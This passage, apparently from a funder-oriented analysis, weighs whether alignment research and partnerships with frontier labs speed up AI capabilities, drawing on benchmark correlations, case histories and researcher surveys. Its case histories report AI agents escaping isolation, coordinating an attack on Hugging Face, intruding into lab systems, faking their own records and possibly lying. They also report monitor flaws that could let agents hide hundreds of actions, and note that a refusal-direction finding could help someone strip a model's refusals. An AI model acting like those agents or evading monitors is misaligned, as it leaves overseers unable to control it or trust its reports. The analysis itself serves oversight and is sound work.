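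They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that they are exactly reversed. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with one another. The researchers counted anything below 40% as low. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour:

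| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| People's or AI judges' preferences between answers (two tests) | 62%, 79% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Hard questions for research on supervising stronger systems (two tests) | 78%, 89% |
| Older tests with deliberately misleading text (three tests) | 46%, 66%, 82% |
| Avoiding social bias (three tests) | −37%, 29%, 33% |
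| Accurate statements of confidence | 20% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards (three tests) | −28% to −43% |
| Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −50% |
| Not flattering the user | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks (three tests) | −81% to −88% |

(The figure for confidence uses accuracy on a general knowledge test instead of the capability score.)

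Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety tests they examined are closely correlated with general capability, so a company could raise those scores just by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on other tests because they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

The two groups are less clearly separated than they appear. Even with 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 33% could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about zero to above 60%. Many of the models came from the same few families, so they were not fully independent.

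A high correlation between safety and capability scores also does not show that safety research made models more capable. Models trained with more compute usually do better on both capability tests and many safety tests, so the scores can rise together even if safety research adds nothing to capability. The researchers found that safety scores mostly correlated about as closely with training compute as with the capability score.

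The study compared different models, but a funder needs to know how a safety method changes a single model, and the results can differ. For example, the Brier score, which measures how good a model's probability estimates are, had a 96% correlation with accuracy across the chat models. Ren and his co-authors noted that it can still be a fair way to compare methods for improving a single model's estimates. Such a method might improve the score without making the model more accurate.

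InstructGPT's raters preferred a small model to one more than 100 times its size, so training can make people like a model much more without making it more capable. Yet Ren and his co-authors found that preferences closely tracked capability across 26 chat models. This is probably because all 26 had already been trained to follow instructions, and the remaining differences came mainly from their general ability.

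The test for supervising stronger systems has a further problem. Its creators wanted questions on which people would struggle to check a model's answers, so that researchers could study ways of checking them. A model's accuracy on those questions is bound to reflect its capability, but that is little evidence of whether a method for checking answers makes a model more capable. Ren and his co-authors reply that many such methods have amounted to ways of getting better answers in mathematics and question-answering.

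The study is most useful to funders as a warning about evidence from grantees. If an applicant reports a better score on a safety test that correlates highly with capability, the funder should ask whether the applicant used a more capable model. Ren and his co-authors think researchers have an incentive to describe capabilities work as safety work to win grants. They doubt that a rule to compare methods only on the same model would last, because researchers have dropped similar conventions before. They would rather use tests where greater capability can't raise the score.

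### The negative alignment tax

Perhaps funders should look for more alignment work that makes models more useful. Some alignment researchers argue for methods with a "negative alignment tax", which make a system both safer and more capable. They think commercial pressure will produce ever more powerful AI whatever safety researchers do, and that companies will adopt a safety method most reliably if they would lose customers without it. Their main example is RLHF, which the leading labs adopted largely for commercial reasons.

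OpenAI's researchers made a milder version of the point in 2022. They worried that a method with a high alignment tax might never be adopted, and saw RLHF's low tax as good news.

The argument's first weakness is that measures of usefulness and alignment may capture almost the same thing. An assistant that ignores instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so training it to obey improves both by definition. It would be better to compare a helpful model that also refuses harmful requests with an equally helpful one that doesn't. Even then, the refusals may make the first model less capable.

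Even if an alignment method makes a model more capable, a lab that funds it may end up with less capability than if it had spent the same amount on a larger model.

Critics also distinguish between two kinds of alignment tax. One is how much usefulness current models lose, on average, from alignment work. The other is how much harder it is to build a safe, very powerful system than a dangerous one. View B is about the second, which can remain large even when the first is negative, meaning that alignment work makes current models more useful. Some critics also argue that RLHF makes matters worse by teaching models to avoid only the bad actions people can recognise, which hides the problem.

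Advocates have also cited o1, a series of reasoning models that OpenAI released in 2024. They attributed its better reasoning and much stronger resistance to jailbreaks to a training method that rewards each step of a model's reasoning, not just the final answer. But one reader pointed out that OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that it had trained o1 this way.

"Negative alignment tax" is a more favourable term for capability spillover. In the worked budget, View A's holders might raise the value of a unit of research from 10 to 12 because labs will be keen to adopt the result, and View B's holders might raise its harm from 8 to 10 for the same reason. At 50% credence in each view, the expected value is still 1, so the method's commercial appeal widens the disagreement without making the research a better or worse use of the budget. It also makes a lab more likely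 to pay for the research itself.

### Interpretability and automated research

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. Its effects on capabilities are especially hard to measure, and Ren and his co-authors left it out because it had no well-established tests. Understanding why a model fails at a task may help researchers design a better one, but the gain would appear in somebody else's later design, with no comparison to show how much the original finding contributed. One researcher with ideas in the area complained that interpretability work could only speed up AI or have no effect on its pace.

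In at least one clear case, an interpretability finding has become a training method. Researchers found that a model's tendency to refuse requests depends largely on a single direction in its internal activity, a pattern they can strengthen or weaken. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiment combined edits to that direction with other safety training to make models resist jailbreaks. The finding improved safety here, but it could also help someone remove a model's refusals.

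Chen et al. also recently tested how alignment methods affect capability, but they looked only for losses. They measured each model's general knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow instructions before and after safety training, and rejected a method if the trained model's entire 95% confidence interval on any of these tests fell below the original model's score. This rule would not have flagged a method that greatly improved the model's mathematics.

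Capability losses were common enough to matter. Human researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten faults, and for three of those faults none of their proposals both passed the capability check and improved the safety score. At least for quick fixes to small models, this is the usual positive alignment tax, where making a model safer reduces its capabilities. Most of the models had two to four billion parameters. Chen and his co-authors also warned that their methods might damage abilities they hadn't tested.

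Later in the project, Claude Sonnet 5 was used to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples. If results like this hold up, a lab could finish some alignment work faster and more cheaply, and perhaps release its models sooner. A standard capability test would not detect this effect.

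The agents' working method could also spill over into capability research, since it isn't specific to safety and Chen and his co-authors published their code. The code may have added little, however, because frontier labs have strong reasons to build such tools themselves. Chen's team also warned that this kind of automation may improve alignment more slowly than capability, because the most serious failures might appear only after an AI agent had worked for days, which would make each test of a remedy slow.

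### From test scores to a harm figure

None of these studies measures the −8 in the worked budget, where a unit of theoretical research is worth +10. To estimate the harm on that scale, a funder would need to know how much sooner the research brings powerful systems, how much the lost time raises the chance of catastrophe, and how much theoretical research of the same cost would lower that chance.

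The guess about ChatGPT shows how such an estimate would work. Suppose, as before, that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 20 and 40 years from now, and that a crucial piece of alignment work needs 25 consecutive years. Losing one to two and a half weeks then lowers the chance of finishing the work in time by about 0.1 to 0.25 percentage points.

If the same money spent on theory would have raised that chance by one percentage point, the harm is between 1 and 2.5 on the worked budget's scale. Capability-adjacent research would then do good on average if credence in View A is above a threshold of about 9% to 20%. If theory would have raised the chance by only 0.2 points, the harm is between 5 and 12.5, and the threshold rises to between 33% and 56%. The threshold depends as much on the value of theory as on the damage done by RLHF, and these measurements provide no evidence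 about the value of theory.

RLHF is also unusual. It became well documented because it succeeded, while most alignment research never becomes part of a popular product. A funder that used RLHF's effect to estimate the harm from a typical grant would probably get too high a figure. But a few successful methods may account for most of the harm, and they are difficult to identify before paying for the research.

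Measurements can still help a funder compare projects. The funder could require grantees to test the same model before and after applying their method, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and to report both gains and losses. It should also ask people which model they would rather use. InstructGPT at first looked slightly worse than GPT-3 on the standard tests OpenAI ran in 2022, so a funder relying on those tests would have concluded that RLHF had no capability spillover.

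## Case histories of partnerships with frontier labs

Arguments about partnerships with labs rest on what happened when people tried them. A funder can test a model before and after a new training method, but nobody can do the same for a seat on a lab's board, a job on its safety team or an agreement to inspect its systems.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a young non-profit. Karnofsky joined its board and, with one other member, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful study of future policy problems, and good basic research.

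Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership itself. It thought the leading industrial labs would be essential to technical safety research, to making concern about AI risk respectable, and to policy discussions once transformative AI seemed close. Only OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were clearly leading industrial labs. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also doubted that anyone could plan well ten years ahead, so it preferred a close relationship with an important lab to a bet on one line of research.

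That is most of View A's case for working with the labs. View B's objection could also have been made at the time. Open Philanthropy observed that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art, and a general support grant would help pay for that.

Hoffman (2017), an early critic, worried more about the endorsement than the money. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, he reasoned that if the grant was small by OpenAI's standards, OpenAI must have wanted something else from it, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's backing as a venture that took safety seriously. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If his count was right, a funder using a proportional split would have needed more than 50% credence in View A to make the grant.

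Open Philanthropy agreed that OpenAI had plenty of other funding, and gave this as a reason for being comfortable with the size of the grant. The money therefore probably sped up OpenAI's research very little. Any large harm by B's standards would have come from the respectability the grant gave OpenAI, which is much harder to measure.

Karnofsky has since acknowledged in an interview that some people think OpenAI has made the world worse by advancing AI and adding to the hype around it. He agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He described the board seat as a way to help with governance at a crucial early stage.

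In a later online discussion, someone who had reread messages from the time said that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had been friendly but relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined. This person thought critics were wrong to suppose that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant, and added that a board member's influence is hard to establish, but that Karnofsky had made room for safety concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them.

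This defence also weakens the case for the grant, because a lab that would have managed without a donor's money had little reason to change its plans to please the donor.

Open Philanthropy had set two tests for renewing the grant after three years: whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing the risks, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was "tangibly helping" OpenAI to become one. Meeting the second test would require an example of something OpenAI did differently as a result, and the later accounts of the board seat don't include one.

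In November 2023 the non-profit's board removed Altman, but he returned after a chaotic week in which employees revolted, according to Fortune (2025). Karnofsky had left the board by then. If the whole board couldn't keep Altman out, one member seems unlikely to have stopped a project that most of the staff wanted.

In 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation arguing that OpenAI had systematically abandoned its original commitment to safety. According to Tech Brew, the magazine drew on memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and on more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while at OpenAI. When Open Philanthropy announced the 2017 grant, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and that they shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

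Amodei now runs Anthropic, and Christiano sits on OpenAI's board. Supporters of View A can say that people who took the danger seriously in 2017 now have power at two of the leading labs, while supporters of View B can say that another lab has joined the race.

### Taking a job at a lab

Most partnerships involve less than a board seat. For example, a researcher who worries about AI risk might take a job at a frontier lab, hoping to do some good there.

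People who hold View A have reasons to encourage others to work at frontier labs. Staff can study unreleased models and object to a plan before the company carries it out. If a careful person turns down the job, the lab will hire somebody else, who may be less careful. People who hold View B reply that the lab gains a skilled worker and a better reputation, and that an employee with shares in the company has a reason to think well of its plans.

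If the next-best candidate would otherwise have taken the job, a new employee adds less benefit as well as less harm. The same is true of research that another lab would soon have done. The good the employee does is only what they do differently from that candidate, such as raising an objection the candidate would have kept quiet about.

Three OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, spoke up in 2026. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* collects some of their posts. Wang said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that the signatories were 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier labs. Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

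OpenAI fired all three around the start of October. Two of them had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own for long periods) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which examined the incident from outside.

OpenAI and the safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it fired nobody for raising safety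 concerns.

The three then wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging it to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor what models do. They warned that their dismissal had frightened former colleagues. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Mowshowitz thought that, whatever had happened, OpenAI had lost three good safety researchers and its staff would now speak less freely.

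In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with dire warnings about where AI was heading. KJZZ reported that the Hugging Face attack had contributed to his decision and that his resignation got lawmakers' attention.

Some safety-minded people have instead chosen to work with the labs. Christiano took a seat on OpenAI's board even though he sees a reasonable chance of an AI catastrophe within months. Someone with his beliefs could as easily have stayed as far from the labs as possible, so this choice depends on more than how dangerous a person thinks AI is.

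The firings support part of each side's case. OpenAI could quickly end the three researchers' influence, so their jobs gave them much less power than optimists might have hoped. But Korbak's work with METR helped the public learn how serious the July incident was, and he could only do it as an employee. If OpenAI fired the three for mishandling information, as it says, their dismissal is weak evidence about how it treats critics.

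### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

An outside evaluator doesn't join the company or endorse its plans, so this kind of partnership should worry people who hold View B the least. But evaluators still need the company to give them access.

In July, OpenAI was testing agents that it had meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, come in to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of this access in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

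OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They agreed on seven questions, one of which came from OpenAI. The scope excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards in training, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

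Wijk and his co-authors couldn't run the main model involved in the attack. The 1,300 or so transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they had AI agents analyse them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. The researchers found that the agents made many mistakes, and they couldn't rule out that some agents had lied.

According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Cotra said that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" during the six days, and that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had stopped at the two days it first offered, the public would have got a less accurate account under the same names.

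Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, complained that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and he thought the intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure mattered more than the part it covered. The Indian Express pointed to a footnote in which the investigators said their work depended on "strong working relationships with companies". The risk of losing access gives evaluators a reason to be polite, even if nobody pays them.

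Still, the investigators described agents faking parts of their own records and pressing other agents to sacrifice their chances for the group. Cotra, writing for herself on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot. The investigators' document is very useful to a holder of View B who wants the public to take the danger seriously.

METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents between 21 July and 11 August. They found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws in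 the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

### Promises of employee-like access

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison. He wrote that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave them. He also quoted METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and said that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. A lab can end a voluntary arrangement after an unwelcome finding, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

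Evaluators still had a strong argument for working inside the labs. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, pointed out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders had usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release. The trouble at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so those tests couldn't have caught it. A day after that paper, Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluators "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on decisions.

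The commitments have so far produced quite different arrangements. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives more of the terms. In November, OpenAI named the research organisations METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their own agreements.

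| Evaluator and lab | Team or length | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No user data, legal data or details of model architecture | Anthropic can request redactions in a few agreed categories, but can't forbid publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
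| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said none of the four could read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to its staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards existed for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

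Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI had the final say over much of what the assessors would investigate. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

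Access improved in one respect. In July the investigators couldn't run the main model behind the attack, but under the November plan METR can run versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. OpenAI acknowledged that it was offering less than METR had proposed.

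Money complicates some of the other arrangements. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Goodfire's work at OpenAI includes debugging training runs and is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. By View B's standards, it is closer to capability-adjacent research than to inspection.

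### Less harm or false assurance

A limited evaluation falsely reassures people when they don't know how little the evaluators saw. In the earlier example, a clean result from a test that catches 90% of dangers lowered a regulator's estimate from 50% to about 9%. If equally skilled evaluators can see only 40% of the places where a problem could be, they will catch 36% of problems, and a clean report should lower the estimate only to 39%. A regulator who mistakes the limited inspection for a full one will lower it to 9% and be far too confident.

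The regulator can correct for this if the evaluators publish their limits, as Wijk and his co-authors did. Transluce says it will list the access it requested and OpenAI's answers, and Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. These rights matter more to someone who holds View B than a few extra weeks on site. The review of OpenAI's monitoring had much weaker disclosure terms, although METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

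Even with disclosure, a lab that chooses what evaluators see can steer them away from its weak points. In the example, the evaluators might then catch 10% of problems instead of 36%, so a clean report would provide almost no reassurance.

So far, the published work has mostly been bad news for the labs. It includes the Hugging Face investigation, the review of OpenAI's monitoring, and METR's October finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The clearest reassurance came when METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. So evaluators seem to have alarmed people more often than they reassured them, at least in 2026.

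Holders of View B could still object, because a lab can fix a flaw that evaluators report and carry on, perhaps with more confidence than before. OpenAI said that the monitoring review had strengthened its safeguards as it expanded the system. If those safeguards let the company use more powerful agents sooner, holders of View B would count some of the evaluators' help as harm, even though everything the evaluators reported was true.

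### What the cases can show

Nobody can observe what would have happened at OpenAI without the 2017 grant, or if all safety researchers had refused to work there. The cases are also few and closely connected, since most centre on OpenAI and the same people keep appearing. The known cases drew public attention partly because something went wrong, so quiet successes and failures are probably missing.

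Both camps nonetheless tend to see each new event as confirmation. They can't both be right, because if A and B are the only possibilities, an event that makes one more likely must make the other less likely. Suppose a funder starts with 50% credence in each. If it thinks the October firings had a 20% chance of happening if View A's account of partnerships is right, and a 40% chance if View B's is, its credence in A's account should fall to 33%. If it thinks the firings were equally likely under both accounts, its credence shouldn't change.

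It helps to decide in advance what would count against each account:

| | Evidence against the claim that the partnership helped | Evidence against the claim that it did harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 grant | Nobody can name a decision OpenAI made differently because of the board seat | OpenAI would have raised the same money and hired the same people anyway |
| Jobs at labs | Labs overrule or dismiss safety staff when their objections become costly | Staff delay a dangerous project, or help the public learn something the lab would have kept quiet |
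| Outside evaluators | Their reports contain nothing new, or labs end their access after criticism | Their reports contain serious new findings, and labs or governments slow down because of them |

The evidence on the grant points weakly against both claims. The later accounts don't mention any decision that the seat changed, and they suggest OpenAI didn't need the money. The simplest reading is that the grant had much less effect than either its supporters or its critics believed, which fits Christiano's general expectation that well-meant work usually makes no difference. But none of this shows whether the endorsement helped OpenAI recruit people who worried about safety.

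There is some evidence on each side about jobs at frontier labs. OpenAI dismissed three outspoken researchers, but one of them had already helped METR investigate the company.

The evaluators' record is the most favourable to partnership. Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to pull back from METR. Six weeks later, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, which had published two unflattering assessments of the company. This is evidence that critical evaluators don't quickly lose their access, though the new agreement gives METR less than it wanted.

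It is much less clear that anyone slowed down because of the evaluators' findings. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI had disclosed the attack before METR investigated it, so California might have sued even without METR's investigation.

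### Half a partnership

A funder can cut a research programme from 50 units to 21, but it can't take 42% of a board seat, so rules that depend on adjusting the size of a project can't be applied to board seats in the same way.

In the worked budget, suppose View A's supporters want to fund a partnership that costs 50 units and is useless at any smaller size. It is worth 500 by A's standards and −400 by B's, the same as 50 units of capability-adjacent research. An even split still gives A 500 and B 100. Because research can be funded in smaller amounts, the two sides could agree on 21 units of it and 79 of the shared project, which gave A 525 and B 150.

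That deal is no longer possible. A's holders refuse to give up the partnership because they could then get at most 400. If the partnership stays, B's holders refuse to move money out of theoretical research because they lose value on every unit they move. A lottery that gave the partnership a 42% chance, with all the remaining money going to the shared project, would restore the averages of 525 and 150, but few foundations would let a lottery decide whether they join a company's board.

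A small change in credence can also have a large effect. Suppose the partnership is the only project of its kind and the funder uses a proportional split. At 49% credence in View A, its holders can't afford the partnership and put their money into the shared project, so the programme is worth 706 by View B's standards. At 50% they can afford it, and the programme's value by those standards falls to 100. A cap of 25 units on disputed work, which was a reasonable compromise for research, would rule out the partnership entirely.

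The two sides can still agree on a shorter partnership, or on conditions such as the right to publish unfavourable findings and to say what the lab refused to show. A holder of View B might accept an evaluation with strong disclosure rights but object to the same evaluation without them, even if both cost the same. A funder could therefore ask holders of View B to help write the conditions, rather than only vote on whether to go ahead.

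It could also ask for a commitment to leave if the lab breaks specific promises. Open Philanthropy's renewal questions were a step in this direction but were too vague to force a decision. A test such as "the lab has given evaluators the access it promised by a certain date" would be easier to apply. A public departure could undo some, though not all, of the respectability a partner had lent the lab, as Coxon's resignation probably did.

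## Surveys of researchers and statements by funders

A funder that wants people who hold View B to help write a grant's conditions needs to know how many people hold anything like View B and what they object to. Surveys of alignment researchers provide some of this information. Some grantmakers have also publicly described how they handle the risk that their grants will speed up AI.

### The AE Studio survey

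In early 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, explain that they recruited almost all of them through a post on LessWrong, a discussion site where people have long argued about the dangers of AI. Respondents rated a series of statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Two of the statements were about capability spillover:

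- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." About 70% disagreed somewhat or strongly.
- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals." About 65% disagreed somewhat or strongly.

The percentages come from *The case for a negative alignment tax*, in which AE Studio's team used them to argue for safety methods that also make models more useful. The other 30% or so either agreed that such research should not be done or took no side.

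Respondents also guessed how the whole community would answer, and they expected much more hostility to capabilities work than there was. Berg and his co-authors think hostility was lower than expected because researchers believe capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment research hardly adds to the speed. But the survey didn't ask for reasons, and some respondents may have thought that alignment research speeds up capabilities a lot but is still worth doing. In the worked budget, Berg and his co-authors' explanation would bring the harm of 8 per unit close to zero, while the other would leave it at 8 and weigh a bigger benefit against it.

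The wording makes the result weaker than it looks. One reader pointed out that "some probability" could mean a tiny one, and that the statement doesn't specify how large the advance in capabilities would be. Someone who thought half of all alignment research did more harm than good could still disagree with both statements. To measure sign conflict, a survey would have to describe a particular kind of project and ask respondents whether the world would be better off without it.

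AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer account, adds that more than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. If about 70% rejected a ban on research with spillover, at least 30% held both opinions. These people fit neither View A nor View B. They probably see neither camp's favoured work as harmful, and if so, the conflict among real researchers is milder than the one between the two stylised views.

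AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who didn't work on alignment. They expected their community to rate AI risk among the most promising causes, but on average respondents preferred global health and animal welfare. In both groups, people misjudged what their colleagues thought. A funder that sets its credences partly by what the field believes should survey the field, because its impression may be badly wrong.

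### Who answered

AE Studio described its respondents as over 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 80% of the sample, or roughly 100 people, had some kind of funding, and about 75% had done alignment work for more than a year. The company generally kept everyone in its analysis, so its reported percentages probably include some people without grants.

Grant-funded researchers may lean towards tolerating spillover for several reasons. A funder has already judged their work worth paying for. People who think most alignment research does harm are less likely to apply for a grant to do it, and few people conclude that their own work is harmful. The survey was also limited to technical researchers, so it left out the lawyers and campaigners whose work holders of View B often favour. Respondents who named an employer worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and METR, among others.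 Nobody named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, although some respondents didn't name an employer.

One person who abandoned the survey found it long and intrusive, and guessed that the people who finished it would be junior and not very involved. AE Studio replied that it took about 15 minutes, earned a $40 donation to charity, and drew answers from people at serious organisations. In its sample, 18% of respondents led or helped to lead an organisation. This reasonably answers the concern about seniority, but it doesn't show that the sample was balanced between views.

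If the 125 respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about eight percentage points. The researchers who did not take part are a larger source of uncertainty. If about 50 more had taken part and all had favoured a ban, they would have cancelled the majority against it. That is possible in a small field, but it would require near-unanimity among them.

AE Studio also had a stake in the answer, since it argues on its website that lasting alignment will be the kind that also makes a model more capable. It published its anonymised data and code, so anyone can check the percentages, but that would not correct any bias in the questions.

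The survey also asked which research directions looked promising. Respondents most favoured interpretability and evaluations, which test what models can and will do. Next came methods for correcting current models, then plans to have AI solve the problem. Theoretical work, which View B's holders fund in the worked budget, came last. A funder that set its credences by how many respondents favoured each direction would give View B very little weight.

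But the same respondents generally thought that alignment research was not on track to succeed before artificial general intelligence arrived, which is also a complaint of View B's supporters. Berg and his co-authors suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. If they are right, an agenda's popularity is poor evidence for the view behind it.

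### Later surveys

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts more broadly and found that those least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety. Reading more about the subject might therefore reduce some of the disagreement, although people may read about it because they are already worried. More reading wouldn't help much with Views A and B, because serious holders of both already know the arguments.

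In June 2026 Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, polled EA Forum users on disputed questions in alignment. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) reports 1,444 votes on 15 statements, an average of about 96 per statement, cast on a scale from full disagreement to full agreement. A panel of 14 researchers had already responded privately to 14 of the statements.

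In CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, 84% of the forum voters expected deceptive AI systems to be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel was almost evenly split. Interpretability had been one of the two most popular directions in AE Studio's survey two years earlier. Different people answered the two surveys, and someone can consistently value a tool now while expecting a cleverer system to defeat it later. Still, many people in the wider community seem to accept View B's main premise, that a dangerous system could look safe to its examiners.

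The choice of respondents could reverse a result. CaML asked whether preventing suffering on an enormous scale was more important, at the margin, than preventing extinction. On a scale from −5 to +5, the forum voters averaged −1.2 and the panel +1.2. A reader estimated that about five of the 14 panellists worked mainly on animal welfare or the possible sentience of AI, and CaML accepted that its panel was unusually concerned with suffering.

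None of the statements in CaML's poll covered which research does harm, but the comments on the poll include a clear example of that concern. Voters considered whether work on giving AI particular values was underrated compared with work on control, which means stopping an untrusted system from doing damage. Max Clarke thought control was a waste of time. Dawn Drescher preferred control as a stopgap that might gain a few years, and worried that an incomplete solution to alignment "can backfire". Drescher was concerned about harm and Clarke only about waste, but the poll's scale would just put them on opposite sides.

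Polls can also lose this information by treating harmful work as merely ineffective. Drescher asked how to record a fear that research on digital minds would backfire, and Tidmarsh replied that CaML thought of such fears as a form of low tractability, meaning that the work is unlikely to achieve much. In the worked budget, following that advice would change View B's score for capability-adjacent research from −8 to 0, and the data would no longer show the conflict.

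Another statement was that robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. Brazilek explained that "disagree" covered both people who think later training is enough and people who think the field needs an entirely new approach. Someone who holds View A and someone who holds View B could therefore both vote "disagree" for opposite reasons.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

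The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to reduce the risk of extinction and other lasting catastrophes, many of them to individual AI safety researchers. In 2023 a prospective donor wrote that they would give the fund $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they weren't worried that AI safety was a front for advancing capabilities. Several of the fund's managers replied, speaking for themselves. They included Linchuan Zhang, who was a researcher at Rethink Priorities, and Oliver Habryka, who headed the organisation that runs LessWrong (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023).

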